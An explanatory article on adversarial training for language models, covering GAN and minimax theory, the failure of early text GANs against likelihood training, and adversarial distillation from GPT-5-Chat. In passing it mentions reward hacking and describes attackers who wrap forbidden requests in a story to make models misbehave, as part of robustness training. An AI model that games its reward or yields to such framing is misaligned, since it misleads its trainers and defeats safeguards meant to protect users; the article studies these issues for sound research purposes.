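# Adversarial training of language models for better and more robust outputs

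## What is adversarial training, and who plays against whom?

Adversarial training is a group of machine-learning methods in which a model learns against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. The opponent may be a second neural network, a person or a search program. When the opponent finds a weakness, training updates the model's parameters to reduce it, and in many methods the opponent then learns too.

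The mathematics came from two lines of work on images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce pictures and another to tell those pictures from real ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on pictures that a search procedure had altered to fool them. Researchers have since applied both ideas to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though the first text versions of Goodfellow's networks did not beat ordinary training.

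### How a language model learns to write

A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one of them, and the text, now one token longer, goes back into the model for the next step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for texts of any length. For a text of three tokens it is

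$$P_\theta(x_1)\times P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\times P_\theta(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the bar means "given". For each prompt, then, the model amounts to a probability distribution over outputs. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy.

Ordinary training maximises likelihood. The trainer takes an existing text and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each actual next token. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Pretraining does this on a huge collection of web text. Fine-tuning repeats this on a smaller, chosen set, often of demonstrations, which are reference outputs by people or a stronger model. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?"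 A pretrained model might continue with a question about Germany, since it only extends the pattern, while the fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in their survey *Neural Text Generation*, write that likelihood training is stable and converges fast but has a theoretical flaw called exposure bias. During training the model always continues correct text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own. After one mistake, it has to continue a text unlike any it trained on, and the problem grows with length. Likelihood training is also limited because its loss compares the model with one particular text, token by token, and doesn't measure whether one whole answer is better than another.

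### Learning from a score

A reward supplies that judgement, as a single number for a finished output. The usual way to learn from it is the policy gradient. The model produces an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, something scores the output, and the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and the gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better $y$ scored than expected. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Likelihood training has the same form, and Lu and colleagues describe it as imitation of reference texts with the reward fixed at 1.

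The scorer can be anything that returns a number, because the update never has to differentiate through it. This is very useful for text, because tokens are discrete. A network that judges images can pass gradients back to the generator to show how each pixel should shift, but a token can't be shifted by a small amount.

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so trainers subtract a baseline. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, a second large network learns to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems, drops that network. As *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, GRPO samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread:

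$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model answers a sum four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token of an output shares that output's advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. If all four answers are wrong, all four advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that any group with equal rewards adds nothing to the gradient, however many of its outputs were wrong. The model therefore learns nothing from an opponent that rejects every output.

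Policies also find ways to a high reward that do not serve the trainer's purpose, which is reward hacking. A common brake is the KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the policy from before the reward training:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

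The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, over outputs that the policy produces. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that many trainers of reasoning models now omit the penalty. The best-known use of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which trainers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between outputs and then train the policy to score well on it.

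### Three kinds of opponent

When two children share a cake, one cuts and the other picks a piece. The cutter can expect to be left with the smaller piece, so the best cut makes that piece as large as possible by dividing the cake in half. This is a minimax game. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks, describes a zero-sum game as one in which the players' costs always add up to zero, and which is solved by minimising in an outer loop and maximising in an inner loop. The outer player plans against the inner player's best reply. In adversarial training, the model is the outer player, and the inner player can be one of three kinds of opponent.

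A discriminator estimates whether a text came from the reference collection or from the language model, which is called the generator. The generator is rewarded when its text passes as a reference text. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and the police, where better detection forces the counterfeiters to improve until nobody can tell their notes from real ones. Passing as a reference text doesn't guarantee quality, because a discriminator that learned from clumsy texts will reward clumsy writing.

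A critic also looks at outputs, but it looks for faults, as an editor does with a draft. It can do so without any reference text to compare with. An editor whose pay depends on the number of corrections will soon correct things that were right, and a critic that earns reward for every complaint has the same problem. One safeguard is a verifier, an outside check such as unit tests or an answer key. The critic can be a copy of the generator. In adversarial self-critique, one role earns reward for finding faults in the model's outputs and the other for leaving none to find. (Reinforcement-learning texts use "critic" for PPO's baseline network too, which is a different thing.)

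An attacker is a person, another model or a search procedure that looks for inputs that make the language model misbehave, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. The model then trains on the prompts that worked.

### The discriminator's game

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game between generator $G$ and discriminator $D$ as

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

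$D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is a reference item. The first term is large when $D$ gives high scores to reference items, and the second when it gives low scores to the generator's. $D$ pushes the sum up and $G$ pushes it down. For any fixed generator they proved that the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

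that is, the frequency of $x$ in the reference collection divided by its frequency in both sources together. Against this discriminator the generator does best by copying the reference distribution exactly, at which point every item scores one half and the value of the game is $-\log 4$, about −1.39. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round. Real networks meet neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues offered their good practical results in place of a guarantee.

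Suppose, for example, that reference texts come in two kinds, A and B, in equal shares, and that the model writes A 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. Early text systems used this score directly as the reward. In a group of ten outputs, nine of kind A and one of kind B, the average score is 0.40. The B output scores 0.43 above the average and each A output scores 0.05 below it, so the update makes B more common. If the discriminator is retrained after each update, the numbers change as follows.

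| Model's share of A | Score of A | Score of B | Model's mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The mean reward peaks at 0.50, where the shares of the two sources are equal. This value means only that the discriminator can no longer tell the sources apart; it doesn't measure the quality of the writing. A weak discriminator would reach that point much sooner.

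Suppose the trainer now freezes the discriminator in its first state. A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.83 whatever the model does, so the model does best by always writing B. When the trainer updates the discriminator, B falls to 0.33 and A rises to 1.00, so the model does best by writing only A. One more update reverses the scores again, a pattern called cycling. The shares of A and B may look balanced when averaged over the whole run, but every saved version of the model writes only one kind of text. A generator that narrows to a few kinds of output like this has undergone mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in the first paper, where they called it "the Helvetica scenario" and traced it to training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

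The model may never swing back to A, because reward training draws its examples from the model itself. Once the model has entirely stopped writing A, no A is sampled to receive the score of 1.00, and the collapse is permanent. Likelihood training draws its examples from the reference collection instead, so it penalizes a model that has given up on A each time an A comes up. Lambert describes the general pattern, in which likelihood training tends to spread probability over everything in the target, while reward training can settle on one high-reward part of it. Lu and colleagues likewise blame the policy gradient for mode collapse in text, since it keeps raising the probability of whichever tokens the discriminator rates highly.

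A KL penalty would solve this only in part, because it prevents a total collapse but doesn't depend on where the target lies. Lambert derives the optimal policy under the penalty, which is the reference model's probability for each output multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With the frozen scores and the original 90% model as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model writes B 15% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 93% at $\beta=0.1$. It reaches the correct share of 50% only near $\beta=0.22$, a value that nobody could pick without already knowing the answer.

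That information has to come from a discriminator that keeps learning on-policy, meaning from outputs the current model has just produced. The two networks are therefore co-trained, taking turns to update. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the discriminator $k$ updates for each generator update, and used $k=1$ in their experiments because it required the least computation. The discriminator can also be too strong. Early in training, it can reject a poor generator's outputs with near certainty, and then $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from. They therefore had the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

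### The attacker's game

Mądry and colleagues put the other root formula at the centre of their work on image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which fits the classifier to the altered pictures.

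Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within $S$, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside $S$ if the step has left it, and repeats. Unlike a discriminator, it has no parameters to learn, and it starts afresh on each picture.

The formula is appealing because a small loss on the worst change in $S$ guarantees that no change in $S$ fools the classifier. But the guarantee depends on finding that worst change, and a weak attack will find only a low loss even when the network is fragile. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. That is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though the researchers allow that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. Against the strongest attacks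 they tried, their trained networks classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in a harder collection.

$S$ is harder to define for prompts than for images. In images, a small change to every pixel reasonably approximates "looks the same to a person". But a prompt can keep its meaning even when every word changes, so no simple distance measure identifies the rewordings that a model should withstand. Trainers can only use the attacks they are able to generate, which narrows the guarantee of robustness.

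### Robustness and quality

Goodfellow's formula compares averages over two collections and concerns quality, meaning how accurate, well written and varied the outputs are on ordinary prompts. Mądry's has a maximum inside it and concerns robustness, which is whether the model still behaves well on inputs designed to make it fail.

A model that performs well is not necessarily robust, or vice versa. Mądry and colleagues started from the fact that networks that classify ordinary pictures very well misclassify near-identical copies. They found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to do well on clean pictures alone. Conversely, a chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly robust against requests for harmful advice, but it is useless.

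Quality and robustness also need different kinds of evidence. A tester can estimate quality from a random sample of prompts, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. A rate of zero means only that those attacks failed. A cleverer attacker might still find one that works, and trying ten thousand more attacks of the same sort would not do much to rule that out. Quality can be hard to measure too, because one part of it can improve while another gets worse. The model that always writes B may write excellent Bs, and scoring its outputs one at a time would not reveal that it has stopped writing As.

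## Why did the first text GANs fail to beat ordinary training?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built a series of text generators that learned by playing Goodfellow's game against a discriminator. These are called text GANs, where GAN stands for "generative adversarial network". The generators were small recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. Much larger models of a different design have since replaced them, but text GANs were the first serious attempt to improve a language model with an opponent, and later methods ran into many of the same problems.

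### The motive: exposure bias

Researchers turned to GANs to fix exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues had already warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that errors can accumulate quickly when a model continues its own text. For example, if a model has a 1% chance at each word of writing something it can't recover from, 18% of its 20-word sentences and 39% of its 50-word sentences will go wrong.

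Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces words of the reference text with the model's own words during training, but the targets stay the same. If the reference is "she moved to New York" and the model's word "Los" replaces "New", training still pushes the model to predict "York" next. Ferenc Huszár showed in 2015 that the method is inconsistent, meaning it is not guaranteed to learn the true distribution even with unlimited data.

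A GAN seemed to remove the mismatch between training and use altogether, because the generator learns from whole texts it has written itself. It also needed no hand-made measure of quality, because the discriminator could learn one from examples. A translation can be compared with a reference translation, but a poem or a chatbot's reply may have no such reference, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN*.

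### Why the gradient stops at a token

Suppose the generator gives the next word a 60% chance of being "cat" and a 40% chance of being "dog", and it samples "cat". A small change to the parameters raises the chance of "cat" to 61%. The sampled word is still "cat", so the discriminator receives the same text and returns the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to the generator's parameters is therefore zero, except at the rare points where the sampled word changes.

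Some researchers skipped the sampling of words and gave the discriminator the generator's word probabilities, which lets the gradient through. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested two such generators. Human raters scored the generators' sentences 1.4 and 1.9 out of 5 for grammar and clarity, against 3.4 for a model trained on likelihood alone. The researchers suggest that the gap may come partly from the two generators' lack of pretraining, since the GANs that sampled words were pretrained.

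Most text GANs kept the draw and used the policy gradient, which needs only the score.

### How SeqGAN worked

SeqGAN was the model for most of what followed. Its training runs as follows:

1. Train the generator on the reference texts by likelihood.
2. Sample texts from the generator, and train the discriminator to tell them from the reference texts.
3. Sample a new text, and use the discriminator to work out a reward for each of its tokens.
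4. Update the generator on these rewards with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.
5. Sample a fresh set of texts, as many as there are reference texts, and retrain the discriminator on both.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because the discriminator judges only complete texts. A single score for a 20-word sentence doesn't indicate which word spoiled it. Yu and colleagues therefore had the generator finish the sentence $N$ times from each position and averaged the scores:

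$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\,y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(Y^{(n)}\big)$$

Each $Y^{(n)}$ is a Monte Carlo completion, which keeps the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_t$ and samples the rest at random. The average score of these completions estimates the average over all possible endings. If the sentence so far is "The minister resigned" and the next word is "after", most endings will be plausible and the average might be 0.5. If the next word is "banana", no ending will make the sentence plausible and the average might be 0.05, so that word gets its own low reward. This takes a lot of computation, since ten completions at each of the first 19 positions of a 20-token sentence means generating 190 extra endings to learn from one sentence.

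Yu and colleagues measured success on an artificial language, produced by a recurrent network with random parameters that they called the oracle. They trained the generator on 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens sampled from the oracle, then used the oracle to compute the probability of each sequence the generator produced. The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. The likelihood model scored 9.04, scheduled sampling 8.99 and SeqGAN 8.74.

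SeqGAN's results on real text also looked good. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged a mixture of human and machine poems. They thought humans had written 54% of SeqGAN's poems, compared with 42% of the likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones. But training was delicate. When the generator had many updates for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

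### RankGAN, MaliGAN and LeakGAN

Three well-known successors each changed one part of this design. *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced RankGAN, which replaced the real-or-fake classifier with a ranker. The ranker ranks a generated sentence among human-written ones by similarity to a human-written reference, and the generator receives a higher reward for a higher rank.

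Che, Li and colleagues (2017) changed the reward in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (MaliGAN). They weighted each sampled text by $D/(1-D)$, divided by the total for the batch. For an ideal discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals the text's frequency in the reference collection divided by its frequency in the generator's output. In the earlier example, the model writes nine As for every B, while the reference shares are equal. The ratio is 0.56 for an A and 5 for a B, so in a batch of nine As and one B, the As together get half the total weight and the B gets the other half. The weighted batch has the reference proportions, and the update approximates likelihood training.

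In *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017), Guo, Lu and colleagues introduced LeakGAN, which passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator at every step, so the generator gets guidance before the sentence is complete. LeakGAN scored 7.04 on the artificial language, far better than SeqGAN's score. In a survey, 62 people judged LeakGAN's news sentences to be real 55% of the time, compared with 24% for SeqGAN's and 65% for actual news.

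Neither that survey nor the comparisons of word overlap on real text included a likelihood model. Guo and colleagues also mention that they sampled from their finished generator at a lower temperature than in training, and this setting turned out to matter more than the discriminator.

### Temperature, and scores that reward repetition

Temperature, $\alpha$, controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The program divides the network's raw scores by $\alpha$ before converting them to probabilities, which raises each probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results. At $\alpha=0.4$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 84%, 15% and 1%. At temperatures near zero, the program always picks the likeliest word. Lower temperatures give safer and less varied text, and changing the temperature requires no training.

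In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) lowered the temperature of an ordinary likelihood model and compared its scores on the artificial language with the GANs' published scores.

| Generator | Score under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
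| Likelihood model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At the default temperature the likelihood model is the worst in the table, but at 0.4 it beats every GAN. The numbers come from different papers, so small differences mean little. For example, Yu and colleagues measured 9.04 for their own likelihood model, and the gap between that and the table's 9.40 is larger than SeqGAN's original improvement.

There is something odd about the 5.50. Guo and colleagues had measured the oracle's own sequences too, and these scored 5.75. A model can't imitate the oracle better than the oracle does, so the score must measure something other than imitation. For a generator $G$ and an oracle distribution $p$, it splits into two parts:

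$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log p(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,p)+H(G)$$

The first part is zero when $G$ copies the oracle perfectly. The second, the entropy $H(G)$, measures how varied the generator's output is, so variety makes the score worse. Suppose the oracle writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. A perfect copy scores 0.67, while a model that writes only A gets a better (lower) score of 0.51. A model gets the best possible score by always writing the oracle's most probable sequence, and at a temperature of 0.001 the likelihood model does almost exactly that.

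The usual score for real text, BLEU, has the same defect. It measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference collection, so a model that keeps repeating one good sentence gets a perfect score. BLEU is also a poor measure of quality. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) computed it for a simple model based on a table of five-word frequencies, which produces incoherent sentences. The model scored 20.67, nearly the same as the training data's 20.73.

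Adversarial training tends to narrow a generator's output, with mode collapse as the extreme case. It could therefore improve these scores without teaching the generator anything new. Caccia and colleagues saw their generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

### The temperature sweep

A fair comparison has to measure both quality and diversity. If one model scores higher on quality and another on diversity, one pair of scores per model can't show which is better. Caccia and colleagues solved this with a temperature sweep, sampling from each model at many temperatures and plotting its quality against its diversity as a curve. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model can produce higher-quality text at any given level of diversity.

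They also took care to give the GANs a good chance. Since tuning every published GAN was impractical, they built one that combined useful features from several, including likelihood pretraining, LeakGAN's leaked features and a reward at each step. They tried combinations of these features in 300 trials per dataset. The likelihood model used the same code with the adversarial part switched off, and had 50 trials per dataset.

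The likelihood model still had the better curve everywhere, on both the artificial language and news sentences. On news, Caccia and colleagues found this lead using both word overlap and a pair of language model scores. The first score measures quality by training a model on real text and testing it on the generated sentences. The second, which also reflects diversity, comes from training a model on the generated sentences and testing it on real text. A generator that leaves out half of the subjects in the news does badly on the second score, because a model trained on its sentences predicts text about the missing subjects poorly.

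At a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood model beat LeakGAN on two measures for news text. Its five-word BLEU score was 0.32, compared with 0.27 for LeakGAN, and the overlap among its own sentences, where lower means more varied, was 0.41, compared with 0.51.

Guo and colleagues had proposed training at a high temperature to keep the output varied. Caccia and colleagues tested this by training 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. The generators adapted to high temperatures by sharpening their probabilities, which made their output less varied at the normal temperature.

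Likelihood training outperformed the GANs even on long sentences, where exposure bias should hurt it most because errors have the most room to accumulate. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less damage than the difficulty of optimising a generator through a discriminator. That is a fair reading, but the experiment compares two whole training methods and doesn't measure exposure bias separately. The GANs may have reduced a real exposure bias problem but lost more quality to the difficulty of optimisation than they gained.

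### Luck and learning rates

Semeniuta and colleagues examined another weakness in the early papers, which reported only each system's best run. A training run depends on a random seed, the number that determines the program's initial parameters and random draws. Semeniuta and colleagues gave each system 100 trials to find good settings, then retrained the best version seven times with new seeds. The GANs' results varied much more than the likelihood model's, and their best results in the search were usually partly due to a lucky seed. Reporting only the best of many runs therefore overstates the performance of an unstable method more than that of a stable one.

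The main measure was the Fréchet distance. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the distance compares the averages and spread of these numbers between generated and real sentences. Unlike BLEU, it is sensitive to missing topics. Lower is better, and the likelihood model scored 0.273 while the best GAN scored 0.316.

The settings that did best in the search also had very low learning rates for the generator after pretraining. By the Fréchet distance, the best setting was the lowest rate tried, which Semeniuta and colleagues describe as equivalent to no GAN training at all. Caccia and colleagues also found that their best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining. The most likely explanation for these results is that adversarial training was making the models worse.

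The best evidence in favor of the GANs comes from human ratings. Raters gave the simplest version of SeqGAN 3.49 out of 5, the likelihood model 3.37, and real sentences 4.27. The difference between the two models is smaller than the variation between SeqGAN's own runs, so it doesn't show that SeqGAN was better. It is consistent with SeqGAN producing more polished but less varied sentences, since raters judged single sentences and couldn't see a lack of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues wrote that neither model was convincingly better than the other.

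### ScratchGAN's reply

Although the best GANs had been those that hardly moved from their pretraining, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed that adversarial training alone could teach a model to write. Their ScratchGAN started from random parameters and never used likelihood training.

ScratchGAN relied on three techniques. The first was a dense reward. Its discriminator scored every token given the words before it, with a reward of $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. A discriminator that judges whole sentences would reject everything an untrained generator writes. Scoring each token also removed the need for SeqGAN's completions, which took a lot of computation. The second technique was a large batch, of 512 sentences or more, to average out the noise in the policy gradient. The third was regularisation of the discriminator, to keep it from memorising the training sentences. A discriminator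 that has memorised them can reject anything new, however well written.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these elements one by one to a version of SeqGAN without pretraining, and the larger batch helped most. This suggests that noisy gradients had been one of the main obstacles. None of the 50 runs of the complete system, each with a different seed, diverged or collapsed.

How ScratchGAN compares with likelihood training depends on the measure. It did slightly better on the Fréchet distance, both on news and on a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. On word overlap it beat the earlier GANs but not the likelihood model, and scores from separate language models suggested its sentences were less varied. The largest gap was in perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about real text as a number of equally likely next words. On news, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154 and the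 likelihood model's was 42.

Each method did best on the measure used to select its models. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues chose among saved versions of ScratchGAN by Fréchet distance, and among likelihood models by perplexity, which likelihood training also minimises. It is reasonable to say that the two methods roughly tied on sentence meaning, but not on grammar. One ScratchGAN sample begins "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". Even a tie was a weak reason to choose adversarial training, which was harder to get working. The team's failed attempts included using groups of several discriminators, progressing from simple to complex discriminators, and updating the discriminator five times for every generator update.

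### What was refuted

By 2020 there was good evidence against the field's founding claim that a discriminator would fix exposure bias and so produce better text than likelihood training. The published gains mostly disappeared when researchers adjusted the temperature, measured diversity and repeated the runs.

However, the evidence covers a narrow kind of model. ScratchGAN's news generator had two recurrent layers of 512 units, and the news collection had a vocabulary of under 6,000 words and no sentence longer than 50 tokens. "Pretraining" in these systems meant likelihood training on the same small collection that the discriminator then used, so adversarial training added another way to learn from those examples but no new data.

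Most text GAN experiments also used a task that is unusual by present standards, free-text generation, which places no outside demands on the output. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, distinguish it from conditional generation, such as translating a sentence or answering a question. Free-text generation aims to reproduce the whole range of a collection, so any loss of variety counts as failure. Someone who asks a question, however, usually wants one good answer and may be happy to give up some variety to get it.

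A capable pretrained model is also a much better starting point for adversarial training. Che and colleagues blamed much of the early trouble on generators whose samples nearly all scored close to zero, which left no good examples to reinforce. A model that already writes fluently produces both good and bad answers to the same prompt, so a discriminator can score some higher than others. None of these experiments tested a discriminator on such a model.

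## Can a discriminator teach a model from examples alone?

Text GANs trained small networks to imitate a collection of sentences. By 2025, researchers were trying discriminators on pretrained models that already answer questions fluently. In the newer task, each prompt comes with a demonstration, such as a stronger model's reply or a published poem, and the model has to learn to answer new prompts as the demonstrator would. The trainer has no verifier to check the answers and no human preferences between them. This is common because people publish many good essays, answers and programs without a way to score them.

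### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

Robotics researchers had already faced this problem. A recording of a skilled driver shows what to do in many situations, but it doesn't include a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon combined this idea with Goodfellow's game in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score in place of the unknown reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the whole answer.

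Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show why such a score is a sensible reward. Take a reward $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and suppose the policy is the best one for that reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. To make the demonstrations as likely as possible under this policy, the trainer should move $\phi$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

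This raises the reward of demonstrated answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers, which is how a discriminator learns. In theory, adversarial imitation therefore has the same goal as ordinary fine-tuning, since both maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The derivation assumes that the policy has fully adapted to the current reward, but in practice it has only taken a step or two towards doing so.

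### Why fine-tuning may fall short

One reason to use the harder method is that demonstrations often leave out the reasoning. For example, 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) makes 24 from the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, but finding this solution may take twenty attempts, and the solution shows none of them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The likelihood of an answer from such a model is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to compute this sum. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum because it only has to score the answers the model produced.

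Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even when demonstrations include the reasoning, fine-tuning gives the model no way to compare alternative steps or recover from a mistake. This is the old worry about exposure bias. It could matter more in a long calculation than in the text GANs' short news sentences, because one wrong step can ruin the answer.

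A small model may also be unable to copy everything a large one does. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. The model being copied has several probability peaks over ten possible outputs, but its imitator can form only one. Fine-tuning spread the imitator's probability across all ten outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on a part of the distribution that the imitator could reach. Text GANs lost variety in the same way, but this may be an advantage for a model that answers questions.

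### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research used a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as the students. Outsiders can read GPT-5-Chat's answers but not the probabilities behind them.

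The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra output, a single score for a whole answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the student's answer is 2 points ahead it is 2.13. Only the difference counts, so the discriminator doesn't need a fixed standard that suits both easy and hard prompts. When Chi and colleagues replaced this loss with the usual real-or-fake one, their smallest Qwen student's main test score fell from 48.9 to 47.9.

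The student writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from their scores using GRPO. Even if all eight score below the teacher's answer, the best one still has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. The discriminator then updates on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's.

Training makes three passes through 200,000 prompts. The first is a warm-up in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator trains on pairs. Chi and colleagues tested the warm-up by removing one half at a time.

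| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Main test | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Both the student and the discriminator need a warm-up. A student that hasn't had one writes answers so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator tells them apart too easily, and a discriminator that hasn't been warmed up gives feedback too uninformative to improve a student that has already been fine-tuned. The two models also need to be well matched in size. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's main score from 48.9 to 47.8.

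### Did the student match its teacher?

Chi and colleagues describe their largest student as comparable to GPT-5-Chat on the main test, which uses 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote its own answer to each prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10.

| Qwen2.5-14B | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
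| Before distillation | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Teacher (GPT-5-Chat) | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

The scale is very compressed. Before any distillation, the student was 1.7 points behind its teacher on LMSYS and 0.1 points ahead on the Vicuna questions, so a final score near the teacher's proves little. The numbers would make sense if each score were the answer's rating as a percentage of the sum of its rating and GPT-4o's, so that 50 meant a tie. An answer rated 9 against GPT-4o's 8 would then score 52.9, and the whole table would fit within about one rating point.

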